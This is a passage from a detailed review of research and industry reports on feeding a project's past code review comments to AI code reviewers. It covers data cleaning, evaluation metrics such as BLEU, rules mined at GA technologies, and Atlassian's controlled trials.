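*LAURA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the use of a project's own history. It adds material to the prompt of an existing model instead of training one. The models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3, both since overtaken by newer ones. For each diff, LAURA retrieves the most similar past diff from the same repository and the most similar one in the same programming language, each with its review comments. If the diff is longer than 2,048 tokens, it retrieves only the same-language example, so large changes get no example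 chosen from the project's history. The prompt also contains the pull request's description, more of the surrounding code, and instructions on how to review.

The 298,494 examples available for retrieval in this experiment all predate 26 December 2024, and the 384 test changes come after it. DeepSeek v3 was released that day, so it is less likely that either model had seen the answers in training.

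Four experienced developers rated the output. With the full system, 20.0% of GPT-4o's reviews fully matched the human comment and 42.2% matched at least partly, compared with 15.4% and 30.7% for GPT-4o alone. Most of that improvement remained when Zhang and colleagues removed only the retrieved examples of past comments, which lowered the scores to 18.2% and 37.8%. Across 384 changes, the examples added about seven full matches, and about 17 matches when full and partial ones are counted together. DeepSeek v3 showed a similar pattern. A difference of seven is weak evidence, because only one developer rated each result in this comparison.

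Zhang and colleagues removed the same-project example and the same-language example together, so the gain could come from either. If most of it came from the same-language example, the model was picking up general habits of Java or Python reviewers. A run that removed only the same-project example would have helped to settle this.

### Cleaning the training comments

Past review comments are noisy training data. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 32% of the CodeReviewer dataset was judged low quality. They read 240 comments from their own data that had passed rule-based filters and found 65 irrelevant or hard to understand. They then filtered the rest with a small language model, which also discarded about 39% of the good comments. They accepted this loss because they thought keeping a bad example did more harm than losing a good one.

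Lin and colleagues found that about 5% of the comments contained only replacement code, with no explanation. Models trained on these comments began to copy the code they had been given, yet their BLEU scores went up.

The most thorough attempt at cleaning the data rewrites comments as well as deleting some. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) used the language model Llama-3.1-70B to grade all 176,613 comments in the CodeReviewer data. They dropped 5,895 as irrelevant and made two new datasets from the rest. For CuREV, Llama rewrote every remaining comment to be clear, short and polite. For CuREV+, it rewrote only the 77,824 comments that had scored poorly, using ten good human comments as style examples for each rewrite.

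Rewriting every comment made them monotonous. In CuREV, the fully rewritten version, 126,340 of the 170,718 comments begin with "consider", compared with 10,797 in CuREV+. CuREV also has fewer comments that begin with "nit", the label for optional requests (at most 1,035, compared with 2,526 in CuREV+). A model trained on CuREV would therefore have a harder time telling preferences from requirements.

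Rewriting can also change what the reviewer asked for. In one thread, a reviewer asked which number should represent an invalid ID. In CuREV, the question becomes advice to return 0 instead of −1, for consistency with "standard error handling conventions". In CuREV+, it becomes a proposal to use neither number. The reviewer had mentioned no convention, so a model trained on the CuREV version would learn a standard that Llama added.

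Deleting comments can also remove useful information. One comment dropped as irrelevant reads "Same here etc :)". It is useless as an example of a good comment, but read with the comment before it, it shows that a request applies in a second place. Zhang and colleagues likewise excluded remarks such as "Ditto, also change this" from their test set. Both decisions make sense for teaching a model to write good comments one at a time, but keeping whole threads and linking the repeated requests would be better for learning a team's standards.

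Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested the cleaned data by fine-tuning the same model on three matched sets of comments. BLEU was 7.71 with the original comments, 11.26 with CuREV and 11.05 with CuREV+. But they scored each model against held-out comments from its own dataset, and most of the CuREV ones begin with "consider". They acknowledge that this repetition may have inflated the CuREV model's score.

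Their other test is more convincing. They gave a second model the code and a review comment, and counted how often its fix exactly matched the human author's. It matched 408 times with the original comments, 445 with CuREV and 463 with CuREV+. The clearer wording evidently helped, though the counts are small for a set of 20,000 changes. Llama also saw the code while rewriting the comments, so it may have added details that the reviewer left out.

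### What agreement with a held-out comment measures

BLEU calculates what share of the single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in the model's comment also occur in the human one. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the model's comment is too short. Suppose the reviewer of the retry loop had written "can we use our retry helper here instead?" and a model wrote "can we use our date helper here instead?" The shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, and the comments are the same length, so there is no length penalty. The product is 1/16 and its fourth root is 1/2, so the model scores 50 out of 100, even though a date helper is no use for a failed network call. Another model writes "replace this loop with `with_retries`", which is what the reviewer wanted, but scores 0 because the two comments have no words in common.

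Average scores in these experiments mostly lie between 7 and 14. At that level, matching a reviewer's wording can affect the score more than matching their judgement, and a gain of a point or two may mean only that the model has learned how reviewers tend to phrase comments.

Reading the comments by hand solves the problem of wording, but a valid comment can still raise a different point from the reviewer's. Hong and Baik give an example where the human wrote "what is 2? make final", asking the author to explain a bare number and mark a variable as constant. Three systems wrote "Braces" instead. The raters accepted this as a useful alternative, but both automatic scores would count it as a failure.

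Lin and colleagues counted 42 applicable comments from the ordinary model, and 22 of them made a different point from the reviewer's. Zhang and colleagues label such comments "Uncertain", and their reported scores imply that 57% of the reviews from the full GPT-4o system fall into this category. They reason that outsiders can't tell whether a project would welcome a plausible suggestion. This limits any rating by people who don't work on the code. Raters in the experience-weighting study disagreed about a proposed function name that looked fine until they checked it against Python's public naming rules. Raters would probably never notice if a suggestion broke a convention that existed only in a team's old reviews.

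Another approach is to judge a comment by the code it leads to. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a training method called CoRAL. The method starts with a model fine-tuned on the CodeReviewer data. This model writes a comment, a second model edits the code to follow it, and a program measures how similar the result is to the human author's real fix. Greater similarity gives a higher reward, and a penalty applies if the first model's language drifts too far from where it started. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to increase its reward.

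This method handles differences in wording well. In one example, a human asks "can you move the declaration outside of the loop?" and a possible model comment suggests initialising the variable before the `for` block. The comments share only the word "the", but either could lead to the same edit. The method raised the median BLEU score from 7.05 to 8.67, while rewarding the model directly for matching the meaning of the human comment raised it only to 7.68. OpenAI's o3-mini rated CoRAL's comment better than the starting model's in 70% of 1,000 pairs and worse in 25%. In a check on 100 pairs, o3-mini's ratings matched a human judge's 76% of the time.

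CoRAL still scores comments against a single right answer, the recorded fix. If the author fixed the retry loop by calling `with_retries`, a comment that asks for the helper can earn a high reward. A comment pointing out that the function returns nothing after three timeouts is just as correct, but it would probably lead the second model to add an error message, and the result would look less like the recorded fix. The method also favours requests that a model can carry out from the code it is given over questions and larger design objections.

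Newer benchmarks score reviews by the problems they find rather than by their wording. Khan and colleagues describe SWR-Bench, which has 1,000 manually checked pull requests, each with a structured list of issues. A language model checks which of those issues the generated review covers. CodeReviewQA separately tests whether a model can recognise what kind of change is needed, find where it belongs and pick the right solution. Atlassian similarly reports offline precision and recall for its reviewer. A list of issues will include a team's own conventions only if whoever compiled it knew them.

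As with the resolution rate, a good score on any of these measures doesn't show that the team's history contributed to it. To test that, researchers could run the same model on the same changes twice, once with the project's own past comments and once with equally relevant comments from another project. Any difference in score would be due to the project's history, even if the scoring were imperfect. None of the experiments above includes this comparison, though a swapped-history test applies the same idea to individual reviewers.

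## Rules extracted from review threads and followed through production

Finding out what happens to a learned rule once a team is working with it requires recording which rules a reviewer model uses on new changes and how developers respond to its comments. Scores on old changes can't show this. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) kept such records for 65 days at GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company, for *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*. The company's internal review system, Kleene, writes rules from old review threads and applies them to new changes. About a fifth of the rules active in that period led to a recorded code change. But when Asada and colleagues traced some of the rules back to the original reviews, they couldn't find much of what the later comments relied on.

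### How Kleene turns a thread into a rule

Kleene first filters a repository's review threads and triages the rest. It then runs a reproduction test, in which a model reviews the original change without seeing the human comment and a judge compares the model's comments with the human one. Kleene keeps the thread only if the model missed the human's point, since the model doesn't need a rule for a point it already makes. Of 974 threads with a recorded test, the model missed the point in 627 (64%).

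Kleene drafts a rule from a surviving thread, or sometimes from several, and revises it in a loop. It checks whether the draft works on the case it came from. If the draft fails, Kleene makes it more specific. If it passes, Kleene makes it more general and checks again, until a check fails. This pushes each rule to be about as broad as the checks allow.

A finished rule has a body and a set of triggers. The body gives the instruction and may include exceptions or example code, while the triggers indicate when the rule might be relevant. During a review, Kleene's rule-based reviewer uses the triggers to select rules, then reads only the bodies of those rules. Its comments go to the person making the change rather than to a separate reviewer. A developer makes any resulting edits in interactive sessions, and Kleene makes them in other sessions.

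Suppose Kleene processed the thread that says "use our retry helper here". A model that saw only the diff wouldn't know that `with_retries` existed, so it would probably miss the point, and Kleene would keep the thread. The first draft of the rule might cover requests in `billing_client.py`. Since that draft would catch the original loop, Kleene would widen it to the orders service and then perhaps to the whole codebase. All of these versions catch the original loop, so checking them against the source can't show which one the reviewer meant.

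### What the reproduction test lets through

Commercial rule miners such as Qodo's select comments that developers acted on, which can include requests that any competent model would make. Kleene's test is meant to filter out those requests, so it is better suited to finding team knowledge that a general model lacks.

A point the model missed isn't necessarily specific to the team, though. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) gave eight leading models the diffs of 350 open-source pull requests, and they detected only 15–31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. Kleene's model reproduced the human's point in 36% of its tests. The two figures come from different data and different judges, so they can't be used to rank the models, but in both cases the models missed most of what people had said. Some of the issues in Kumar's benchmark are ordinary mistakes, such as code that handles positive error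 values but not negative ones. If a model overlooks a mistake like that in Kleene's test, the thread survives and may become a rule that restates good practice. Such a rule could still help a team whose model keeps making the same omission, but it isn't evidence that the model learned something about the team.

The test also doesn't distinguish conventions from personal preferences. If one reviewer likes early returns and nobody else cares, a model reviewing the code without that reviewer's comment probably won't suggest them, so the comment will pass the test for the same reason a real convention would. Similar comments from other reviewers would help separate the two, but many rules may not have them. Among 12 rules that Asada and colleagues examined closely, eight came from a single thread and four from two. Kleene then applies each rule to everyone's changes in the repository. It doesn't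 try to predict what the original reviewer would say about other code.

Kleene stores the judge's verdict and reasoning but not the comments being compared, so nobody can check whether the judge wrongly decided that two comments made different points.

### From a rule to a code change

The production trace began with 508 rules. Of these, 464 had at least one review opportunity, meaning that the rule-based reviewer ran in the rule's repository while the rule was in place. The reviewer names the rule behind each candidate comment it writes, then either presents or withholds the comment. Kleene can record the decision on a presented comment, such as fixing the code or declining to. The counts below cover 16 repositories.

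| Stage reached | Rules | Share of the 464 rules | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one review opportunity | 464 | 100% | |
| Named in a candidate comment | 259 | 55.8% | 1,799 |
| Named in a comment that Kleene presented | 195 | 42.0% | 885 |
| Named in a presented comment with a recorded code change | 94 | 20.3% | 190 |

The biggest loss came before the reviewer wrote any comments, when no candidate mentioned 205 of the rules. The reviewer also withheld about half of the comments it wrote, including every comment on 63 of the rules. Asada and colleagues don't know whether it was right to withhold them.

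Some of the 190 comments with code changes may have had little to do with the change, because Kleene runs several reviewers and two of them can comment on something that a single edit fixes. Asada and colleagues recounted using only the 132 comments that didn't share a code change with another reviewer's comment, and 73 rules still had at least one such comment. People made most of the edits themselves. Interactive sessions account for 139 of the 190 comments and 77 of the 94 rules, so the result doesn't mainly come from one AI component responding to another's comments. As with the resolution rate, a recorded fix doesn't prove that the comment was right.

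About 21% of the presented comments led to a recorded change. Developers don't act on every human comment either. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that at ByteDance, developers later modified 35–46% of the code that human reviewers had flagged. ByteDance counts any later edit to the flagged lines, whatever the reason, so its measure is looser than Kleene's.

The trace also shows that rules reached people who weren't involved in the original review. Asada and colleagues found 180 chains in which a rule connected an old thread to a later fixed comment. In 122 of them, the account running the later session belonged to neither the original pull request's author nor anyone who had commented in the old thread. In 91 of those 122, a developer made the edit by hand.

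A chain doesn't establish that the reviewer's original point was preserved. Asada and colleagues followed one chain about retries in detail. A reviewer had argued that a background job should get as many retries after a certain error as after a temporary fault, because the team might release a fix in the meantime. Kleene turned this into a rule to check whether something else could resolve a failure before the retries run out. Fifty-one days later, the reviewer model cited the rule when reviewing code that received an unrecognised value from an outside system, logged it and saved an empty result. Later steps accepted the empty result, so the job never tried again. The recorded change made the code raise an error instead.

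Both cases concern a failure that might go away if the program tried again later, but the original reviewer was discussing how many attempts to allow, while the later comment was about code that hid the failure. An experienced engineer might connect the two, and might also have objected to the empty result without any rule. The same rule appeared in 47 comments, seven of which had a recorded code change.

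### Why nobody may hear from a rule

A rule may go unmentioned in comments because nobody changed the kind of code it covers, because its triggers didn't match a relevant change and the rule wasn't retrieved, or because the reviewer read the rule and found that the code already complied.

All three could happen to a rule about the retry helper. If nobody touched a network call for 65 days, the rule never applied. If its trigger mentions "a hand-written retry loop" but an author switches on the network library's own retry setting, the reviewer may never open the rule. If everyone on the team now uses `with_retries`, the reviewer has nothing to flag, but the rule would still matter when a newcomer joins.

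A team might delete an irrelevant rule, rewrite the triggers of one that wasn't retrieved, and leave alone one that correctly produced no comments. Kleene's records can't distinguish these cases, because they include the rule named in each comment but not the rules the reviewer opened. The reviewer might also have used a rule in its reasoning without naming it. But unattributed comments can't explain much of the gap, because Asada and colleagues could identify the named rule in all but 43 of the reviewer's 1,842 candidates.

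A lack of reviews is also a poor explanation in general, since the unnamed rules had a median of 27 review opportunities, compared with 34 for the named ones. But an opportunity only means that the reviewer ran in the repository, not that the change contained anything relevant to the rule.

Retrieval failures can be common in systems of this kind. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a test in which a coding agent worked on tasks involving Next.js, a web framework. The agent had access to a "skill", a package of instructions it could open when needed, which contained Next.js documentation. In 56% of cases, it never opened the skill. Vercel was testing its own material, not review rules, but the result suggests checking a rule's triggers before concluding that the rule is useless.

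Putting every rule into the prompt would avoid the problem, but the longer prompt could make the model perform worse. Kumar found that all eight models were worse at finding reviewers' issues when their prompts included more information about the surrounding code, even though the longest prompts were only about 2,500 tokens. Hundreds of rule bodies would be far longer.

Asada and colleagues recommend recording which rules the reviewer consulted and judged inapplicable. This would more reliably identify the rules that correctly produced no comment, but it wouldn't distinguish irrelevant rules from those the reviewer failed to retrieve. To tell those apart, a person would have to read some of the changes on which the reviewer didn't open a rule and decide whether it should have.

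### How many unused rules chance would leave

Some rules would go unnamed even if all of them were equally useful, because there are only so many comments to go round. Asada and colleagues estimated how many with a null model, a calculation of what chance alone would produce. Suppose a repository has N rules and its comments name a rule C times in total, each time choosing at random with equal chances. One choice misses a particular rule with probability 1 − 1/N. All C choices miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^C. Adding this up over the N rules gives the expected number that no comment names:

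```
N(1 − 1/N)^C
```

With 30 rules and 60 attributions, the chance that a given rule is never named is (29/30)^60, or about 0.13. About 4 of the 30 rules would therefore go unnamed, even with an average of two attributions per rule. With only 10 attributions, about 21 would go unnamed.

Asada and colleagues did this calculation for each repository and added the results. Chance would leave 130 of the 464 rules (28.0%) unnamed, compared with the 205 (44.2%) they observed. Most of the 130 come from differences between busy and quiet repositories. If all 464 rules had belonged to a single repository, 1,799 random attributions would have left only about 10 unnamed. So a large part of the unnamed total reflects where people were working and is very little evidence about the quality of the rules.

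Ordinary differences between the rules are enough to explain the other 75 that went unnamed. The expected number of unnamed rules is lowest when every rule has an equal chance of being named, so any unevenness raises it. In the example with 30 rules and 60 attributions, suppose three rules receive half of the attributions. The other 27 rules share the remaining 30, and about nine of them will go unnamed instead of four. Kleene's attributions were similarly uneven, with the 50 most-named rules receiving 62.5% of them. The equal-chance calculation also ignores when rules went live, so it treats a rule added in the last week the same as one that was there throughout.

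A reviewer will naturally use some rules more than others, because a team may write API endpoints every day and change its billing calculations twice a year. But a model may also use some rules more often than the team needs. Vijayvergiya, Salawa and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review*, found signs of this in AutoCommenter, Google's reviewer for written best practices. It cited 330 different best-practice pages, but 85 of them accounted for 90% of its comments. Its most cited page appeared in 9.9% of its comments, but in only 4.3% of human reviewers' comments. This was partly because the model tended to give some pages higher confidence scores than others, whether or not it was right. A similar bias in Kleene's reviewer would leave good rules unused, and the attribution counts would make those rules look unnecessary.

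### What later comments took from the rules

To test whether a comment that names a rule actually uses the team's knowledge, Asada and colleagues read all 103 comments that named any of 12 rules. They chose the 12 from 145 rules that each had at least one presented comment and at least one withheld by the reviewer. They took ten from a fixed arbitrary order and added two that they had already read closely.

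A model divided the rules into clauses and compared them with the original review threads. Later comments had cited 56 of these clauses as reasons. Of the 56, two were explicit in a source thread, 38 added conditions or steps to a corresponding passage, and Asada and colleagues could not locate a source for the other 16. All 12 rules had at least one clause that went beyond its source, and nine had at least one with no located source. The pattern is much the same without the two hand-picked rules.

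One rule began with a review thread about limits on a list of ids. The reviewer had asked for two keywords in the schema, which describes the data a program accepts. A keyword can, for example, cap the number of items in a list. While writing the rule, Kleene added a clause about how much work it takes to process each element. That clause later appeared as the stated reason for a comment, although nobody in the original thread had raised that concern.

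The added reason is sensible, but it isn't specific to GA technologies. Palo Alto Networks' *Array does not have a maximum number of items* describes a standard security check for the same missing limit and warns that huge lists can slow or crash a system. A model could have learned this from public material. The team asked for the two keywords in its thread, but the reason given in the later comment probably came from general knowledge.

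Kleene's design leads to such additions because its rewriting loop broadens a draft rule that already works on its source thread. Some additions tell the reviewer to consider side effects before acting, allow for a situation the thread never mentions, or declare something out of scope. Review comments rarely include these details, and a rule without them can be too blunt to use. But when a model supplies them, the rule is partly the team's standard and partly the model's guess at it, and a developer reading the rule can't tell which parts are which. Asada and colleagues don't claim that the additions made the rules better or worse. When they compared rules with their source threads on 20 constructed changes, the rules did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance.

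The exact split of the 56 clauses is less certain than the general pattern. After the model coded the clauses, one author compared the coding with the source threads and judged it supported for 11 of the 12 rules. The author checked rule by rule, so we don't know how often a person would agree with the model about an individual clause. A clause without a located source may also reflect something the reviewer believed and said elsewhere, such as in team chat.

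The comments differed just as much in what the reviewer requested. Asada and colleagues used 24 of the 103 comments to compare a presented request with a withheld comment for each rule. Of the other 79, only 32 contained a request for a change, two contained a request that depended on something the reviewer couldn't check, and 45 contained no request. In 17 of those 45, the reviewer explained that the rule didn't apply. In another 27, the reviewer said the rule applied but made no request, either because the change could wait (14 comments) or because the code already achieved the rule's purpose (13). In the last one, the reviewer quoted the rule without giving either reason.

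Deferring a fix can be reasonable. Under one rule, developers should combine code that has the same trigger, arguments and side effects into a single definition, so that readers don't have to wonder whether the resemblance is a coincidence. The reviewer found such a duplicate and recorded that the rule applied, but let the duplicate stay because the author had left a to-do note and a link to the issue. The rule makes no exception for acknowledged duplicates. The reviewer decided that the note served the rule's purpose by explaining the duplicate to readers, as a sensible colleague might have. But a count of attributions would include this comment as one more use of the rule, the same as a comment requiring a fix.

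The withheld comments may explain part of the large drop from comments written to comments presented. None of the 12 that Asada and colleagues selected for close reading requested a change. If the rest are similar, Kleene's reviewer often writes a comment to record that it has no change to request, and then rightly withholds it. In six of the 12 cases, one of the authors traced the decision to a condition or exception in the rule. In five the reason came from outside the rule, and in one it came from both. So the exceptions in a rule seem to affect what a reviewer lets pass, though the reviewer also uses judgement that nobody wrote down for it. Of all 103 comments, 98 gave at least one reason that wasn't in the rule they named.

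### Choosing rules in advance

If most rules never lead to a code change, a team might want to discard the weak ones early. Asada and colleagues tested whether a rule's properties at deployment could predict whether it was worth keeping. They recorded four structural properties of each rule: its number of triggers, its length, whether it contained a block of code, and whether it contained a concrete example. A language model also labelled each rule's main concern, such as correctness or testing, and rated the rule in four other ways, including how general it was and how precise its instructions to the reviewer were.

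To check the labels, one author labelled 80 of the rules independently. Asada and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They had decided beforehand to use a label in the main analysis only if κ reached 0.40. Agreement was 0.67 on the rule's main concern but only 0.17 to 0.35 on the other four ratings, so they left those four out of the main analysis. If a person and a model reading the same text can't agree on how general a rule is, it will be hard for a team to use generality as a test of quality.

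They then fitted a statistical model to the rules from 15 repositories and used it to rank the rules in the sixteenth, repeating this for each repository. The best version used only the four structural properties. It ranked a rule that later produced a presented comment above one from the same repository that didn't 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the rule's main concern lowered this to 48%, probably because the kinds of rule vary so much between repositories.

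A ranking that is right 56% of the time is of little practical use. If a team had kept the top half of the rules in each repository, it would have retained 105 (53.8%) of the 195 rules that later produced a presented comment and discarded the other 90. Keeping the same number at random would have retained about 96 (49.2%). The gain is nine rules, or 4.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to +9.5 points, so there may be no gain.

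Asada and colleagues found that a rule's exposure in production helped predict whether it would lead to code changes when they pooled all the rules, but not when they compared rules within the same repository. Given one rule that led to changes and one that didn't, a model based on exposure alone picked the right one about 70% of the time in the pooled data. Within a repository it was right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, because rules in the same repository nearly all have the same exposure. In one repository, each of the 33 rules had 77 review opportunities, while in another, each of the 29 rules had only five. The pooled result therefore mostly distinguished busy repositories from quiet ones. A company that ranks the rules from all its repositories together could easily make this mistake and delete the rules learned from its quieter teams.

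The test only examined whether experience in other repositories could rank rules that had no record of their own, so it doesn't show that useful rules are impossible to predict. It also treated a presented comment as a sign that a rule was useful, but the close reading of the 12 rules shows that a comment can reveal little about what the rule contributed.

Other companies judge a rule by its record after it has been in use. Sun and colleagues describe how ByteDance checks a daily sample of BitsAI-CR's comments for correctness and tracks how often developers later edit the lines each rule flags. A rule whose comments are correct but ignored becomes a candidate for removal. One such comment flagged an unexplained number, 100, in Go code. The comment was consistent with Go's coding standards, but the developer gave it a thumbs-down.

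For Go code, developers edited the flagged lines in about 15% of cases over the first ten weeks, and in about 20% after ByteDance had expanded the set to 73 rules. ByteDance began removing weak rules in week 14, and by week 18 the rate had reached 26.7%. Developers benefit because they see fewer comments they don't want, but removing the rules with the lowest rates raises the average even if the remaining rules don't improve. For example, if one rule leads to edits in 10 of 100 cases and another in 30 of 100, the average is 20%. Removing the first rule raises the average to 30% but reduces the number of edits from 40 to 30.

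Google's pruning of AutoCommenter had the same effect. Vijayvergiya and colleagues asked 15 developers to rate about 370 comments and identified 17 best-practice pages that led to unhelpful comments. Based on past feedback, leaving out those pages would have raised the share of comments that developers found useful from 54% to 66%. Google then suppressed five similar pages as well.

Neither system shows how well this works for rules specific to one team. Google's pages are company-wide guidance, and ByteDance took some of its rules from automatic code checkers and the rest from human review comments. Sun and colleagues' examples of rules from review comments cover spelling errors, duplicate code and unclear comments, which reviewers anywhere might raise. Of the 12 experienced users they interviewed, 11 asked for customisable rules. A rule that matters to only one team may also produce too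 few comments for its rate to be reliable. If it produces two comments in a month and authors ignore both, that could easily be chance.

Asada and colleagues suggest separating the creation of a rule from the decision to keep it. A team would deploy new rules provisionally and review them later, using more evidence than counts of comments and fixes. The team could get that evidence by running a change twice, once with the rule and once with the thread it came from, to see whether the rule adds anything. They haven't tried using this to decide which rules to keep.

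### One company and no control group

The production results come from a single company, and the people using Kleene had volunteered. Developers who choose a tool are probably more willing to act on its comments than those required to use it, so the share of rules that led to code changes might be lower elsewhere. That share might be higher in a system that reads every rule on every review, since Kleene can miss a rule at the trigger stage. GA technologies can't release the rules or the production records because they contain confidential product information, so other researchers can't repeat the clause audit on the same material.

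During the 65 days, Kleene's developers changed the mix of reviewers, the knowledge available to those reviewers and the pipeline that produces rules, so Asada and colleagues don't attribute differences over time to any particular change. They also had no comparable set of rules from a pipeline without the reproduction test, so it is unknown whether the test selects better rules than, for example, choosing the threads where code authors applied the fix.

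The lack of a control group matters most for the 190 comments with recorded code changes. Nobody reviewed the same production changes with the rules switched off, so some of those comments might have appeared anyway. The reproduction test shows only that a model once missed a point on one old change, not that it would have missed the problem on a different change weeks later, especially if the rule had come to include general advice by then.

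## Controlled trials that show a model past reviews

In a controlled trial, a model reviews comparable changes with and without material from the project's past, a comparison that Kleene's production records lack. Atlassian has run such trials on its commercial reviewer model, and Asada and colleagues ran a small one on Kleene's rules.

### Conventions that a model can't infer from the code

Past reviews can help only with problems that the model would otherwise miss. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) looked for such problems by planting one bug in each of five Python functions and having Claude review each function five times without a specification. Claude found these textbook bugs, such as a leap-year calculation that ignores the century rule, in all 25 reviews.

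The next five bugs each broke a professional convention in code that otherwise looked sensible. Claude found three of them every time and a fourth in four reviews out of five. It never found the fifth, which was in a function that estimates an interest rate between two known rates. The convention in bond markets is to do this on a logarithmic scale, but the planted code used a linear one. In all five reviews, Claude questioned whether the input was sorted and then said the function was correct.

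The code contained clues to the three bugs that Claude always found. For example, one function divided by a fixed 365 days when calculating part of an annual insurance premium, which looks suspicious even to a programmer who knows nothing about insurance.

For a third experiment, Zietsman used five new bugs and four reviewers. The table shows how many of five reviews found each bug.

| Convention that the code broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
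|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the gas industry's day begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the required reserves, which should have been 30 minutes for jets and 45 for piston aircraft. In all five of its reviews, Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule, so a team that trusted those reviews would have been worse off than one that knew the figures were unchecked.

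All these conventions are published, so newer models may know more of them. But public training data won't cover one company's internal conventions, such as using `with_retries`. Zietsman makes the same point about internal policies and notes that a public experiment can't test them directly.

Two accidents during the experiments show how little information can be enough for a model to detect a problem. In the first run with professional conventions, each function's docstring (the short description at its top) stated the correct convention, so Claude only had to compare the code with the description. Zietsman replaced the docstrings with neutral ones and started again. The gas function contained an unused import of a Python tool for handling time differences. After Zietsman removed that line, Amazon Q's detections fell from five out of five to two out of five.

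The experiments are small, and Zietsman chose the later bugs because they seemed hard to infer. The 100 reviews in the table provide much less evidence than 100 independent reviews would, because repeated reviews nearly always gave the same result. Zietsman compared the models with automated tests that caught every bug, but somebody who knew where the bugs were wrote those tests. Apart from the accidental docstrings, no model reviewed the code again with the missing convention in its prompt.

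In *SGCR*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) put human-written, project-specific rules in the prompt. Developers adopted 42% of the resulting suggestions, a relative increase of 90.9% over a reviewer model without the rules, which implies that they adopted about 22% of that model's suggestions. Atlassian's trials instead tested whether a model could benefit from old changes and review comments that nobody had turned into rules.

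### Similar past changes at Atlassian

Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes how Rovo Dev, the company's AI code reviewer, uses past pull requests. Rovo Dev first finds the current pull request's ticket in Jira, Atlassian's issue tracker, then searches the same repository for past tickets with a similar meaning. If one scores at least 0.75 for similarity, the tool can add the earlier pull request's diff, its review conversation, or both to the model's prompt.

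The search compares descriptions of the work, not the code. In the retry example, a ticket called "Invoice requests fail when billing is busy" might lead to a past ticket about unreliable courier requests, where a reviewer had asked for the helper. But if the author had added the same loop while working on "Show invoices on the account page", the search would probably return earlier work on account pages, and the model wouldn't see the reviewer's comment about the helper.

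Atlassian first ran an offline test on 3,492 past changes, 2,620 of which had a valid Jira ticket. Few of these changes had a similar enough predecessor, and the largest sample contained 220 changes, about 6% of the total. Precision and recall here are based on matches with human reviewers' comments. Each cell below gives the score without the added context, then with it.

| Measure | Similar diff (190 changes) | Review comments (204 changes) | Both (220 changes) |
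|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.055 → 0.070 (p = 0.37) | 0.071 → 0.093 (p = 0.29) | 0.059 → 0.083 (p = 0.17) |
| Recall | 0.080 → 0.080 (p = 0.98) | 0.077 → 0.074 (p = 0.86) | 0.073 → 0.098 (p = 0.21) |
| "precisionPerfect" | 0.016 → 0.032 (p = 0.26) | 0.020 → 0.049 (p = 0.08) | 0.014 → 0.045 (p = 0.03) |
| "recallPerfect" | 0.068 → 0.074 (p = 0.78) | 0.059 → 0.069 (p = 0.59) | 0.055 → 0.091 (p = 0.06) |

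The scores are low partly because of the single-answer problem with held-out comments. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the tool, seems to use the same benchmark, since it also starts with 3,492 changes and has 2,620 left after removing those without tickets. In that paper, a comment matched only if it was within ten lines of the human one and a language model judged the two highly similar.

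The "both" sample is larger than either of the others, so some of its 220 changes probably had only a diff or only comments. The samples also had different scores before Atlassian added anything, so comparing one column with another is risky.

Atlassian draws attention to the one p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the context had no effect. If Atlassian had run 12 independent tests of a useless feature, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would have been

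```
1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46
```

The real tests overlap because they reuse many of the same changes and their measures are related, so 46% is only a rough guide. The Bonferroni correction, which is valid whether or not tests overlap, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, here 12, to give about 0.004. The result Atlassian highlights misses this threshold, with a p-value of 0.0345, about eight times as high.

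The result looks even weaker as a count. Atlassian doesn't define "precisionPerfect", but all six of its values correspond to whole numbers of changes, so it is probably the share of changes on which every comment matched a human one. With both kinds of context, the count rose from 3 of 220 changes to 10. The p-value matches a paired t-test in which nine changes gained a perfect score and two lost one. An exact sign test, which suits such small counts better, gives 0.065 for that split.

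Eleven of the 12 scores rose, which is mildly encouraging. But the offline test isn't enough to show that the context helped.

Atlassian also tried searching other repositories for similar tickets. This increased the number of changes with context from 220 to 245, but none of the four measures improved significantly. Atlassian's conclusion that the gains "evaporated" is too strong, because precision rose from 0.056 to 0.080, almost the same gain as in the same-repository test, with a slightly lower p-value (0.13). Recall and the two "perfect" measures improved less than in that test.

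Atlassian's explanation is still sensible. Changes from other repositories mention different files, classes and frameworks, and in two cases that Atlassian examined, they either made no difference to the review or made it worse. Atlassian therefore limited the search to the project's own repository. The trial doesn't show whether a project's own history is better than another's, because Atlassian added other repositories to the search without removing the project's own.

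### A ten-point gain and an unequal comparison

Atlassian next tested the feature on live pull requests at one of its own sites. Only 34 runs received context from similar work, and their resolution rate was 59.3%, against a baseline of 45.9%. Atlassian also reports that engineers rated comments in 8.8% of these runs, up from 4%, but that is only three runs.

A much larger trial followed on customers' pull requests from 5 to 12 March 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model.

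| Group | Runs | Comments per run | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 7,777 | 2.28 | 31.9% |
| Similar diff only | Not given | Not given | 36.9% |
| Similar diff and review comments | 875 | 2.11 | 41.9% |

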